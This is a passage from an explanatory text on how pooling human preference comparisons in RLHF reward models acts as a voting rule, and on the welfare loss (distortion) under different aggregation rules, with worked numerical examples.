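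KTO also assumes that marks from different people mean the same thing, and that users who press a button resemble those who don't. Users may also give a thumbs up to flattery. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split each comparison into one good and one bad answer. Splitting pairs this way adds the assumption that the losing answer is bad, when it may be good.

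### "Slightly better" and "much better"

In graded comparisons, the threshold model applies to the difference between two answers. Under it, a person says "much better" if the difference exceeds a personal threshold and "slightly better" if it is smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first labelled "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better" (58.6%).

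Repeats like these could be used to estimate the utility difference behind each label. Someone who picks an answer with probability P on each occasion makes the same choice twice with probability P² + (1 − P)². The two rates then correspond to P of about 85% and 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these give utility differences of about 1.7 and 0.9, so "much better" would indicate about twice the difference of "slightly better". There are far too few data to rely on this ratio, since a gap of 15 percentage points between groups this small could easily be chance. The calculation also ignores that participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

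How a developer uses the labels matters as much as how accurate they are. Suppose that in the 90/10 example the majority always says "slightly better" and the minority always says "much better". Because the majority makes errors, 56 of every 100 comparisons favour answer 2 slightly, 34 favour answer 1 slightly and 10 favour answer 1 by a lot. If the developer uses the labels to set margins between the two scores, no choice of margins puts answer 1 ahead. When the scores are equal, each comparison pushes them apart with a force between 0.5 and 1, depending on its margin. The majority's net 22 comparisons for answer 2 therefore exert a total force of at least 11, which is more than the minority's 10 comparisons for answer 1 can offset.

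The developer could instead use the labels as target probabilities. If "slightly better" counts as 0.6 and "much better" as 1, the average target for answer 2 is 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.4 = 0.47, so answer 1 wins. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the average is 0.505 and answer 2 wins. Graded labels can therefore correct the mistake that plain comparisons make, but only if the developer gives them suitable values. Even a target of 0.6 would give the wrong result if answer 2 were worth −3 to the minority, because answer 1 would still win.

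### Decisions from ordered categories

Some researchers avoid giving the categories numerical values. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study how to decide who should receive a treatment when its results fall into ordered categories. In their approach, a person benefits if they end up in a strictly better category with the treatment than they would without it. The decision-maker specifies the utility gained by treating someone who benefits, g, and the utility lost by treating someone who doesn't, l. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of benefit is greater than l / (g + l), which is one half when g and l are equal.

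In the relabelling example, moving from B to A benefits the 60% who give A a rating of 3. The rule favours A if l / (g + l) is below 0.6, meaning the loss is less than 1.5 times the gain. This is the same condition as before, except that the decision-maker must now openly state the relative size of gains and losses. The rule simplifies a lot in other cases, because it treats a fall of four categories the same as no change.

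The probability of benefit is often unknown because each person receives only one of the two options. Suppose half of the people who see answer C rate it 1 and half rate it 3, and a different group gives answer D the same ratings. Switching everyone from C to D might affect nobody, or it might help half of them and hurt the rest, so the probability of benefit could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Zhang and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best decision. When gains and losses are both possible, this means comparing the midpoint of the range, here 25%, with l / (g + l). Thumbs from ordinary use have the same problem, because users normally see only one answer to each request. A developer can solve it by asking the same people to rate both answers and keeping each person's two ratings together.

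## What rule does a system apply when it pools many people's comparisons?

Fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons applies a voting rule, even though the developer didn't choose one. If the model can give each answer any score, it ranks the answers by the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in 18th-century France. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. With comparisons, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer drawn at random.

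### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out in full, has two steps. Take one prompt and unlimited comparisons, and suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison independently from the same distribution, D. Write P(y, z) for the win rate of answer y against answer z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. To make the recorded choices as probable as possible, the fitting procedure picks the scores r that minimise the loss

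L = − Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of answers.

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score must be zero. For answer y it is

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) × Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

where the sum now covers the competitors z. Setting this to zero gives

Σ D(z) P(y, z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the Borda score the fitted model predicts. So the model predicts each answer's overall share of wins exactly, even if it mispredicts every individual pair.

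The second step turns this equation into a ranking. Define f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)), which is the share of wins the model predicts for an answer with score t. This function is the same for every answer, and it always increases with t. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), an answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. (An answer drawn against itself counts as half a win, because σ(0) is one half.)

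The result concerns only the order of the scores and depends on how the developer pairs the answers. If some pairs come up more often than independent draws would produce, f is no longer the same for every answer and the order can differ from Borda's. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also follows the Borda count. With either method, the answer with the highest Borda score gains the most relative to its probability under the starting model.

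Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in the first step in 1929 to rate the players in a tournament, and Bradley and Terry, among others, later found it independently. They assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true of their data. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in 2023. Ranking by Borda score and ranking by utility give the same order if everyone has the same utilities, so the choice of rule matters only when people differ.

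### Broad acceptability over intense support

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first group | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility for the second group | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Fitted score | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0 |

Suppose at first that only answers 1 and 2 exist. The first group picks answer 1 in 99.3% of comparisons, and the second group picks answer 2 in 99.8%. Answer 2 therefore wins overall, as it should, but with only 50.2% of comparisons. Both groups are almost certain in their choices, so the second group's gain of 6 counts for hardly more than the first group's loss of 5.

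Adding answer 3, which is nobody's favourite, puts answer 1 ahead of answer 2, 0.62 to 0.55, although nobody's opinion of answers 1 and 2 has changed. Answer 1 wins 86% of its comparisons with answer 3, because both groups prefer answer 1. Answer 2 wins only 63% of its comparisons with answer 3, because the first group slightly prefers answer 3. Arrow's theorem, which a later section explains, shows how hard it is for any rule based on rankings to avoid this kind of dependence on other answers. Training then magnifies the lead. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and λ = 0.1, the trained model gives answer 1 about 96% of the time.

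The outcome also depends on how often the developer samples each answer. In this example, answer 3 reverses the order once it makes up about 1% of the sampled answers. In a variant where answer 3 is worth 4 to everyone, Shirali and colleagues find that raising its share from 2% to 4% reverses the order. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the effect, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number. People's error rate also matters. If the three answers in the variant are equally common, answer 1 leads when choice sensitivity is 1, but answer 2 leads when it is 0.5. As with a single person, less consistent choices carry more information about how strongly people prefer an answer.

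Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that are acceptable to many people over answers with intense support. Such a rule can produce a good compromise, but its critics say it rewards blandness. An example from Shirali and colleagues fits the criticism. One third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The last third value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative and have the highest Borda score.

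The same tendency can help a minority. In the 90/10 example, answer 2 wins when it faces only answer 1. Suppose the developer also samples two bad answers, each worth −5 to everyone. Answer 1 beats them 99.6% of the time, but answer 2 beats them only 89.8% of the time, because the minority finds it even worse than they are. If all four answers are equally common, answer 1 has the higher Borda score, 0.733 to 0.714. If answer 2 were worth −3 to the minority instead of −10, it would correctly lead, 0.759 to 0.732. The bad answers act like a well-placed threshold on a rating scale because their value lies between those two values. If they were worth −12, answer 2 would lead in both cases.

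Shirali and colleagues also looked for such differences in survey data. They used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They inferred utilities for Republicans, Democrats and others from each group's answers, and treated the four possible replies as competing options. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the reply one step above it had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as a competitor also changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose the question for this purpose and had to assume a model of choice to infer utilities. The case therefore shows that realistic opinions can produce the problem, but not how often they do.

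### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have used data prepared this way. This filtering changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many competitors each one beats by majority. Every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so the sum on the left side of the equation is that count.

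Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes errors. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in majority comparisons. Under Copeland, A comes first with two wins. Under Borda, B comes first with 0.63 to A's 0.57, because everyone prefers B to C and 40% of people put A last.

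If an answer wins every majority vote, raising its score always reduces the loss, so the best score is infinite. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite. The penalty also adds a term to f that increases with the score, so the ranking by number of wins still holds when every pair counts equally.

The rankings alone don't show whether A or B has the higher average utility, but a majority vote discards evidence that could help, because it treats a 56% win the same as a 99% win. In the 90/10 example with two bad answers, the 89.8% win rate showed that some people strongly disliked answer 2. A majority vote drops that information and ranks answer 2 first because it beat every other answer.

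### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often produces many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording. Since a Borda score is an average over competitors, adding versions of one answer gives that answer more weight in every other answer's score. Take A, B and C again, and add three paraphrases of B. If people choose evenly between versions of B, each version gets half a point against each other version, while A gets 0.6 points against each of them. A's Borda score is now 0.58 and B's is 0.57, so A has overtaken B even though people's preferences haven't changed.

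Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting isn't robust to near-duplicates, and they proposed a weighting to correct it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method represents answers as points in a space and weights each answer by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. A small penalty keeps the scores finite. If A, B and C occupy regions of equal size, the four versions of B share one third of the weight between them. The weighted Borda scores are 0.57 for A and 0.63 for each version of B, the same as before.

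The guarantee holds only if nearby points have similar win rates, and the developer has to choose a measure of distance that makes this true. That can be difficult, since adding the word "not" to medical advice barely changes the text but may reverse everyone's opinion of it.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone has consistent preferences and prefers answer y to answer z, an unrestricted reward model always gives y a higher score. Anyone who prefers y to z also prefers y to everything they rank below z, so y must have the higher Borda score. Real reward models, however, compute scores from features of the answers using a limited set of parameters. This lets them score answers that no annotator has seen, but it also means that their scores can't all be set independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction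 can reverse even a unanimous preference.

Linear reward models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains what goes wrong with an example of one person and three answers. Each answer has two features, and the person values a unit of the first at 0.5 and a unit of the second at 1. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1), so their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and the person prefers c to b. The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, so making one weight larger in size makes the other smaller.

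Two of the three comparisons, a over b and a over c, involve large differences in the first feature. Scoring these pairs further apart reduces the loss a lot, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature, with weights of about 0.998 and 0.056. This gives c a score of −0.094, below b's score of 0, although the person prefers c to b. Weights in the person's own proportions would rank all three answers correctly, but their loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights. The fitted weights have a lower loss because the wider gaps in the two easy comparisons reduce it by more than the small error on b and c increases it.

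Developers don't usually impose such a strict budget, but disagreement between people has a similar effect. If some people prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large score difference in either direction increases the loss, which keeps the weights small. In Ge and colleagues' example, two groups rank three answers in opposite orders, and each answer has a slightly altered copy. Both groups prefer the altered version of one answer to the original, but the disputed comparisons determine the weights, and those weights rank the original higher. This failure occurs even though the developer knows everyone's complete ranking, and it affects every loss function in a broad class, not only the Bradley–Terry loss.

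Taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that this step makes a linear model reproduce the majority's full ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But they also prove that any linear method that uses only majority results must sometimes violate unanimity. Their own method fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the answer with the most majority wins among those the linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This method respects unanimity and majority rankings, but it requires knowing which preferences are unanimous. They present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

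The failure persists in some more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if their parameters are suitably bounded. In each case they build an example that is too large for the model. For polynomials of degree d, the example has d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A modern reward model has far more parameters than these, but it uses them for a vast number of prompts at once, so the theorems don't establish how often the failure occurs in practice.

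Hollender and Kraiczy also find that linear models respect unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared answers are all the same length and point equally often in every direction. No feature then gets more than its share of the budget. Real comparisons aren't distributed this way, but a developer could get closer by selecting or reweighting them. Even then, the model can contradict the majority's ranking.

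Unanimity is rare in a large group of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a judge compares answers under each of them. A rule that violates unanimity can then give the higher score to an answer that is worse on every principle.

Greater flexibility also can't make a model with fixed scores fit majorities that form a cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with three answers. Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. To fit each win rate of 2/3, the preferred answer must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. These differences would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but differences between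 fixed scores must add up to 0, so even an unrestricted model can do no better than give all three answers the same score. A coarse model that can't tell some of the answers apart avoids the cycle, but it loses real distinctions between them.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's prediction error into these two parts. In their experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, more detail couldn't increase the total error, because the model could ignore the extra detail. The rise at high levels of detail therefore probably reflects limited data or imperfect fitting as well as cycles.

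### When RLHF follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF has worked so well despite these failures because real data have a structure that avoids some of them. Developers usually pay for only one judgement of each pair, since a second would double the cost. If exactly one person judges each possible pair of answers to a prompt, every win rate in the data is 0 or 1, as after a majority vote, and an unrestricted reward model follows the Copeland rule. An answer that beats all the others then gets the highest score, and if the judgements form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

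The theorem assumes that each pair of answers gets one judgement, which is plausible, and that every pair is judged, which is true less often. Xiao and colleagues point to the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected, which do cover every pair. But if one annotator ranks all the answers, the "majority" preference that the model reproduces is that one person's. Many public datasets contain only two answers per prompt, and for these the theorem implies only that the chosen answer gets the higher score.

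A more serious problem is that a majority of the recorded judgements may not match a majority of the population. In the example with A, B and C, 60% of people prefer A to each of the others. If a different randomly chosen person judges each of these two pairs, the chance that A wins both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so A would not appear as the Condorcet winner in most such datasets.

A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If each prompt gets only one judgement and 60% of those judgements go one way, the effect is the same as a 60% win rate. To the extent that the model generalises across prompts, it follows the Borda count again. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues therefore applies best to a model that fits each prompt separately, which is not how developers want a reward model to behave.

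Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", since it results from saving money on annotators. They recommend that developers who collect several judgements per pair take a majority vote before fitting. This vote respects unanimous preferences as well as majorities if everyone gives a complete ranking and the model is unrestricted. With a single judgement per pair, the result can still fail to respect a unanimous preference, because three judgements that form a cycle lead to three equal scores.

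They also question whether the majority's favourite should always win. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, they suggest the model give each answer in those proportions, so that it doesn't ignore the minority. But neither this rule nor majority rule accounts for how much people care. In the 90/10 example, matching the proportions means giving answer 2 in 56% of cases, for an average utility of 0.16, while always giving answer 1 would achieve 0.5.

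### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a way to detect disagreement that a single score hides. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and assumes that its scores follow a normal distribution. The predicted chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

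Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the scale into levels and predicts a probability for each. Both learn from ordinary comparisons and don't need to know who made them.

A developer can detect an answer's spread by comparing its win rates against different competitors. In the 90/10 example with two bad answers, answer 2 beats answer 1 but does worse than answer 1 against the bad answers. Giving each answer a single score cannot fit both results. If all the other answers have a standard deviation of 1, the win rates imply that answer 2 has one of about 3.2, which suggests that people disagree about it. Without the bad answers, the developer would have only the 56% win rate, which is consistent with any spread.

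The 2023 experiments used a public Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. The two purposes stood in for different groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the mixture without labels showing each comparison's purpose. They then measured how often the reward models scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. When they judged each answer by the low end of its predicted range, the better version of their method roughly halved this rate compared with an ordinary reward model, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

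Judging answers by the low end of the range is cautious, but it doesn't necessarily maximise average utility. Under the normal version, whichever of two answers wins more than half of their comparisons always has the higher fitted mean, because a normal distribution is symmetric. In the 90/10 example, the fitted mean of answer 2 is therefore about 0.5 higher than that of answer 1, although its true average utility is 0.6 lower. The cautious rule corrects this, because answer 1 scores about 3 points more than answer 2 at the fifth percentile. But if answer 2 were worth −3 to the minority, the rule would still choose answer 1, even though answer 2 would then have the higher average utility.

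## How much welfare can be lost when only rankings are known?

Every rule for pooling preferences goes wrong in some cases, so a developer choosing between rules needs to know how badly each one can fail. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure called distortion. It compares the average utility of the best option with that of the option the rule picks, in the worst case consistent with the available information. The classic results assume everyone ranks all the options without errors, so the rule has complete ordinal information and no cardinal information.

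### The definition

Write ū(x) for the average utility of option x, and ū(f) for the average utility of whatever rule f picks. Then

distortion(f) = max [ maxₓ ū(x) / ū(f) ]

where the outer maximum covers all possible rankings and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 4 may deliver only a quarter of the average utility that was available. If the rule picks at random, ū(f) is the average it delivers in expectation.

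This ratio is meaningful only if utilities have a zero point and a unit. In the 90/10 example, the two answers have average utilities of 0.5 and −0.1, a ratio of −5. Adding 10 to all utilities changes nobody's choices, but the ratio becomes 10.5/9.9, or about 1.06. The unit matters because one person who prefers B may care a million times as much as the 99 who prefer A, and we can't rule this out from rankings alone. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) points out that, without some restriction on utilities, no rule does much better than picking an option at random.

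Researchers therefore normalise utilities. The most common method, called unit-sum, assumes that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. This is a strong assumption about comparisons between people, and in the 90/10 example it removes the difference in stakes that made answer 1 better. If the minority's utility for answer 2 becomes the zero point of their scale, their normalised utilities are 1 for answer 1 and 0 for answer 2. The majority's are 1/3 and 2/3. Answer 2 now has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4. Unit-sum distortion measures the loss from not knowing how each person divides a fixed total between the options, but not the loss from ignoring that some people have more at stake than others.

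### Two options

Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, and the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. Majority rule picks A, which has an average utility of 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. B's average is 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.74, which is 2.84 times as high. As the majority shrinks towards half and its members approach indifference, the averages approach 0.25 and 0.75, and the ratio approaches 3.

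When a majority chooses between two options, the losing option's average value can be at most 3 times the winner's. At least half of the people value the winner at 0.5 or more, so its average is at least 0.25. The two averages add up to 1, so the loser's is at most 0.75. A larger majority lowers this limit. With 90% support, the winner averages at least 0.45 and the loser at most 0.55, a ratio of 1.22.

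When people split evenly, any rule that picks a single option can produce a ratio of 3, because the supporters of that option may be the indifferent ones. Tossing a coin limits the ratio to 1.5, because it gives an expected average utility of 0.5 whatever the utilities are, and the better option averages at most 0.75.

### How Borda can lose everything

Suppose one person ranks four options a, c, d, b and another ranks them b, c, d, a. Under Borda, c wins with four points, while a and b get three each and d gets two. But the first person may value only a, and the second only b, each at 1. Then c is worth nothing to either of them, while a and b each have an average value of 0.5. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) credits Procaccia and Rosenschein with proving that Borda's distortion has no upper limit.

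Picking a is safer than picking c, Borda's choice, because the first person's favourite of four options must be worth at least 1/4 to them. In the worst case, the first person is indifferent and the second wants only b, so a averages 0.125 and b averages 0.625, a ratio of 5. A coin toss between a and b never has a ratio above 2. It reaches 2 when each person values their favourite and c equally, at 0.5 each, which makes c the best option and Borda right. The rankings are the same in all these cases, so Borda picks c even when second places are worth nothing.

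### More options

Plurality, which picks the option ranked first by the most people, limits how much welfare can be lost. With m options, the winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the people. Each of them values it at 1/m or more, because a favourite can't be worth less than the average option. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m². Caragiannis and Procaccia published this bound in 2011, and later work showed that no deterministic rule (one that always picks the same option for the same rankings) can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

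An example with ten options shows why. Eight of the options are each the first choice of one eighth of the people. Half of the people rank X second, and the other half rank Y second. If the rule picks X, it may be worth nothing, because everyone may value only their first choice. Suppose the rule instead picks one of the eight favourites, whose supporters rank X second. Those supporters may value all ten options equally, and everyone else may give their favourite no value. Its average value is then 1/8 × 1/10 = 0.0125. The people who rank Y second may value Y and their first choice at 0.5 each, so Y averages about 0.26, which is 21 times as much. With 100 options, the same construction gives a ratio of about 2,450.

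Lotteries greatly reduce the loss, but Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2012 that the distortion of lotteries must still grow with the square root of m, the number of options. Suppose that ten of 100 options are each the first choice of a tenth of the people. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten a probability of 10% or less. If that option's supporters value it at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values every option at 0.01, its average value is 0.109 and that of every other option is 0.009. The lottery's expected value is then at most 0.019, so the best option is worth at least 5.7 times as much.

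Ebadian and colleagues found a lottery whose distortion is at most 2√m, which is 20 for 100 options. Half the time it picks any option at random. Otherwise it draws a committee of √m options and picks one of them at random. It draws the committee so that, for any rival option, on average fewer than 1/√m of people prefer the rival to every member. Everyone else finds some member at least as good as the rival, so the members' average utilities add up to at least the rival's minus 1/√m. Picking one member at random gives 1/√m of that total, which reduces the subtracted term to 1/m. The other half of the lottery makes up for this term, because a random option is worth 1/m to everyone on average.

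The rule works by representing as many people as possible. A lottery that gives little probability to a large group's favourites can lose a lot of welfare, because that group may be the one that cares about the outcome. Language models usually pick their answers at random, so they can act as lotteries, although an individual user may still get a bad answer.

### Utility as closeness

The bounds are much smaller if people and options are points in one space, and each person's loss from an option is their distance to it. Political scientists use models like this, with axes such as left to right. The rule uses only each person's ranking of the options by distance, and the goal is to minimise the average distance. The rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the average distance to the option it picks and the smallest average distance to any option. Distances in a shared space are all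 on one scale, so researchers don't normalise them.

Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. This limits the welfare loss in the Borda example. Suppose each of the two people stands at their favourite option, the first at a and the second at b. Option a is then at distance zero from the first person, and its distance from the second is the distance between a and b. Both people rank c above the other's favourite, so c is at most that distance from each of them. The total distance from the two people to c is therefore at most twice their total distance to a.

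Deterministic rules can't guarantee a ratio below 3 here either. If half the people stand midway between two options and the other half stand at b, then a has an average distance of 0.75 and b has 0.25, but the rankings show only an even split. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that a ratio of 3 is always achievable. Their rule, plurality matching, looks for an option a for which it can assign everyone a partner, using each person as a partner exactly once, so that everyone likes a at least as much as their partner's favourite. The hard part of the proof is showing that such an option always exists. The bound then follows for any rival b:

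1. A person's distance to a is at most their distance to their partner's favourite. That is at most their distance to b plus the distance from b to the partner's favourite.
2. Summed over everyone, this gives the total distance to b plus the distances from b to each person's favourite.
3. The distance from b to a person's favourite is at most twice that person's distance to b, because their favourite is no further from them than b is.
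4. The total distance to a is therefore at most three times the total distance to b.

Lotteries help less than they do with unit-sum utilities. Picking a random person's favourite has a distortion of 3, and no lottery can guarantee less than about 2.113. Moses Charikar and colleagues were the first to get clearly below 3, reaching 2.753 in 2024. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) reached 2.5 by tossing a coin between two lotteries. The first is a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparison. In the second, people gradually veto their least favourite options. Each lottery has a ratio close to 3 in an example where the other's is close to 2.

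A month later, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, which leaves almost no room for improvement. They also found that the guarantee depends on the form of the question. A rule that uses only pairwise win rates can't guarantee a distortion below 3, but one that uses how often each option is the favourite in every group of three can guarantee 7/3, or about 2.33.

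These small constants depend on a restrictive assumption. In the 90/10 example, answer 2 is worse than answer 1 by 10.5 for the minority, so the two answers must be at least 10.5 apart, and nobody can be close to both. Members of the majority, who prefer answer 2 by only 0.5, must be at least 5 away from it and 5.5 away from answer 1. The smallest possible average distances are 4.95 for answer 1 and 5.55 for answer 2, a ratio of only 1.12. The model therefore cannot represent a majority that is happy with both answers and a minority that finds one of them intolerable.

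### Is the worst case a fair test?

With unit-sum utilities, distortion grows as slowly under plurality as under any deterministic rule, while under Borda and Copeland it is unbounded. Few specialists would defend plurality on other grounds, because it ignores everything below first place and similar options can split the vote. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, say that such counterintuitive findings have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems.

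One objection is that a guarantee of 100 with ten options is weak, and that plurality loses its lead when the model of utility changes. According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), plurality's distortion in the metric model is 2m − 1, or 19 with ten options, where 3 is possible. Plurality matching has the opposite weakness. In the four-option example it may pick c, which may be worth nothing under unit-sum utilities. Some rules, such as pruned plurality veto, do well in both models. This rule first removes options with very few first-choice votes. Each remaining option gets a token for every person who ranks it first, and people take turns removing a token from their least favourite option that still has one. The last option with a token wins. Alipour and Goyal report that the rule's distortion grows at the best possible rate in both models.

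A developer who has a particular set of rankings can also choose a rule that suits them, rather than one that does well on the worst possible set. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, three people rank three options: the first a, b, c, the second b, a, c, and the third a, c, b. Plurality picks a. If the first and third people value all three options equally and the second wants only b, then b is 2.5 times as good as a. A computer can search for the lottery that makes this ratio as small as possible in the worst case. That lottery picks a with probability 59% and b with probability 41%, and its ratio is at most 1.54. This method still guards against the worst utilities, but only among those consistent with the rankings people gave.

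The case against Borda also depends on the rankings being free of errors. When choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, Borda and Copeland have better guarantees than plurality.

### Utilities that depend on known features

A language model can give so many different answers that a bound based on the number of options is of little use. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) derives bounds based on the number of features, d, instead. Each option has d features and each person has d weights, and both sets of numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. An option's utility for a person is the sum of its features, weighted by that person's weights, as in a linear reward model. The paper's model also requires the options to be varied enough that, for each person, some mixture of them has features that match that person's weights.

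The unit-sum model is the special case in which every option has its own feature, so the earlier lower bounds still apply with d in place of m. For deterministic rules, the distortion must grow at least as fast as d². Ge and colleagues give a rule with an upper bound of d³. The rule shortlists the option with the most of each feature, then holds a plurality vote on the shortlist. Each person gives at least one feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the option with the most of that feature has at least 1/d of it. Each person's favourite on the shortlist is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them, and the winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the people, which gives the d³ bound.

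Their lottery adapts the committee method and has a distortion of at most 2√d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and a million possible answers, the bound is about 6.3, compared with 2,000 for the original version. Near-duplicates also do less harm with linear utilities, because a copy has the same features as the original and doesn't change anyone's utility for other answers. Under unit-sum, adding a copy spreads each person's fixed total utility over more answers.

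Running the lottery requires knowing the features. When the features are unknown, the best bound the researchers found for a lottery grows in proportion to d, and they leave open whether a deterministic rule can have any bound that depends only on d.

Ge and colleagues tested their rules on film ratings, with 100 users and 25 films at a time, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. For each set of rankings, they calculated the worst ratio over all the weights consistent with them. As expected, rules tuned to the particular rankings did best. The ratios fell as the number of features rose, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise with the number of features. They conclude that using rankings in place of utilities matters less in practice when options have more features.

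Two small datasets are weak evidence for that, and the researchers had to construct the features themselves. The model also restricts every utility to between 0 and 1, so no answer can have negative value for anyone, and nobody can lose more than 1 from a bad choice. The offended minority's loss of 10.5 therefore has to be scaled down to fit this range before the guarantee applies.

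## How much is lost when choices are noisy, and which training method loses least?

The guarantees for complete rankings assume that people choose without errors, and such choices carry no information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one person's errors do carry this information, but comparisons pooled from many people reveal much less of it, even in unlimited numbers. The pooled comparisons still contain enough information to limit the welfare loss, however many possible answers there are.

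### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose a developer asks each of a very large number of people to compare answers 1 and 2 once, and choice sensitivity is 1. In one population, half prefer answer 1 by 1 unit of utility and the other half prefer answer 2 by the same amount. The first half pick answer 1 in 73% of cases and the second half in 27%, so answer 1's win rate is 50%. The two answers also have equal average utility.

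In another population, 10% of people prefer answer 1 by 10, and 90% prefer answer 2 by 0.223. The minority almost always pick answer 1, and the majority pick it 44.4% of the time. Answer 1's win rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.444, or 50% again. But answer 1 is better on average by 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.223, or about 0.8.

In both cases, the developer sees choices that look like fair coin tosses. If the two answers were swapped in the second population, the win rate would still be 50%, but answer 2 would be better by 0.8. So the developer can't tell from this anonymous feedback which answer is better or by how much.

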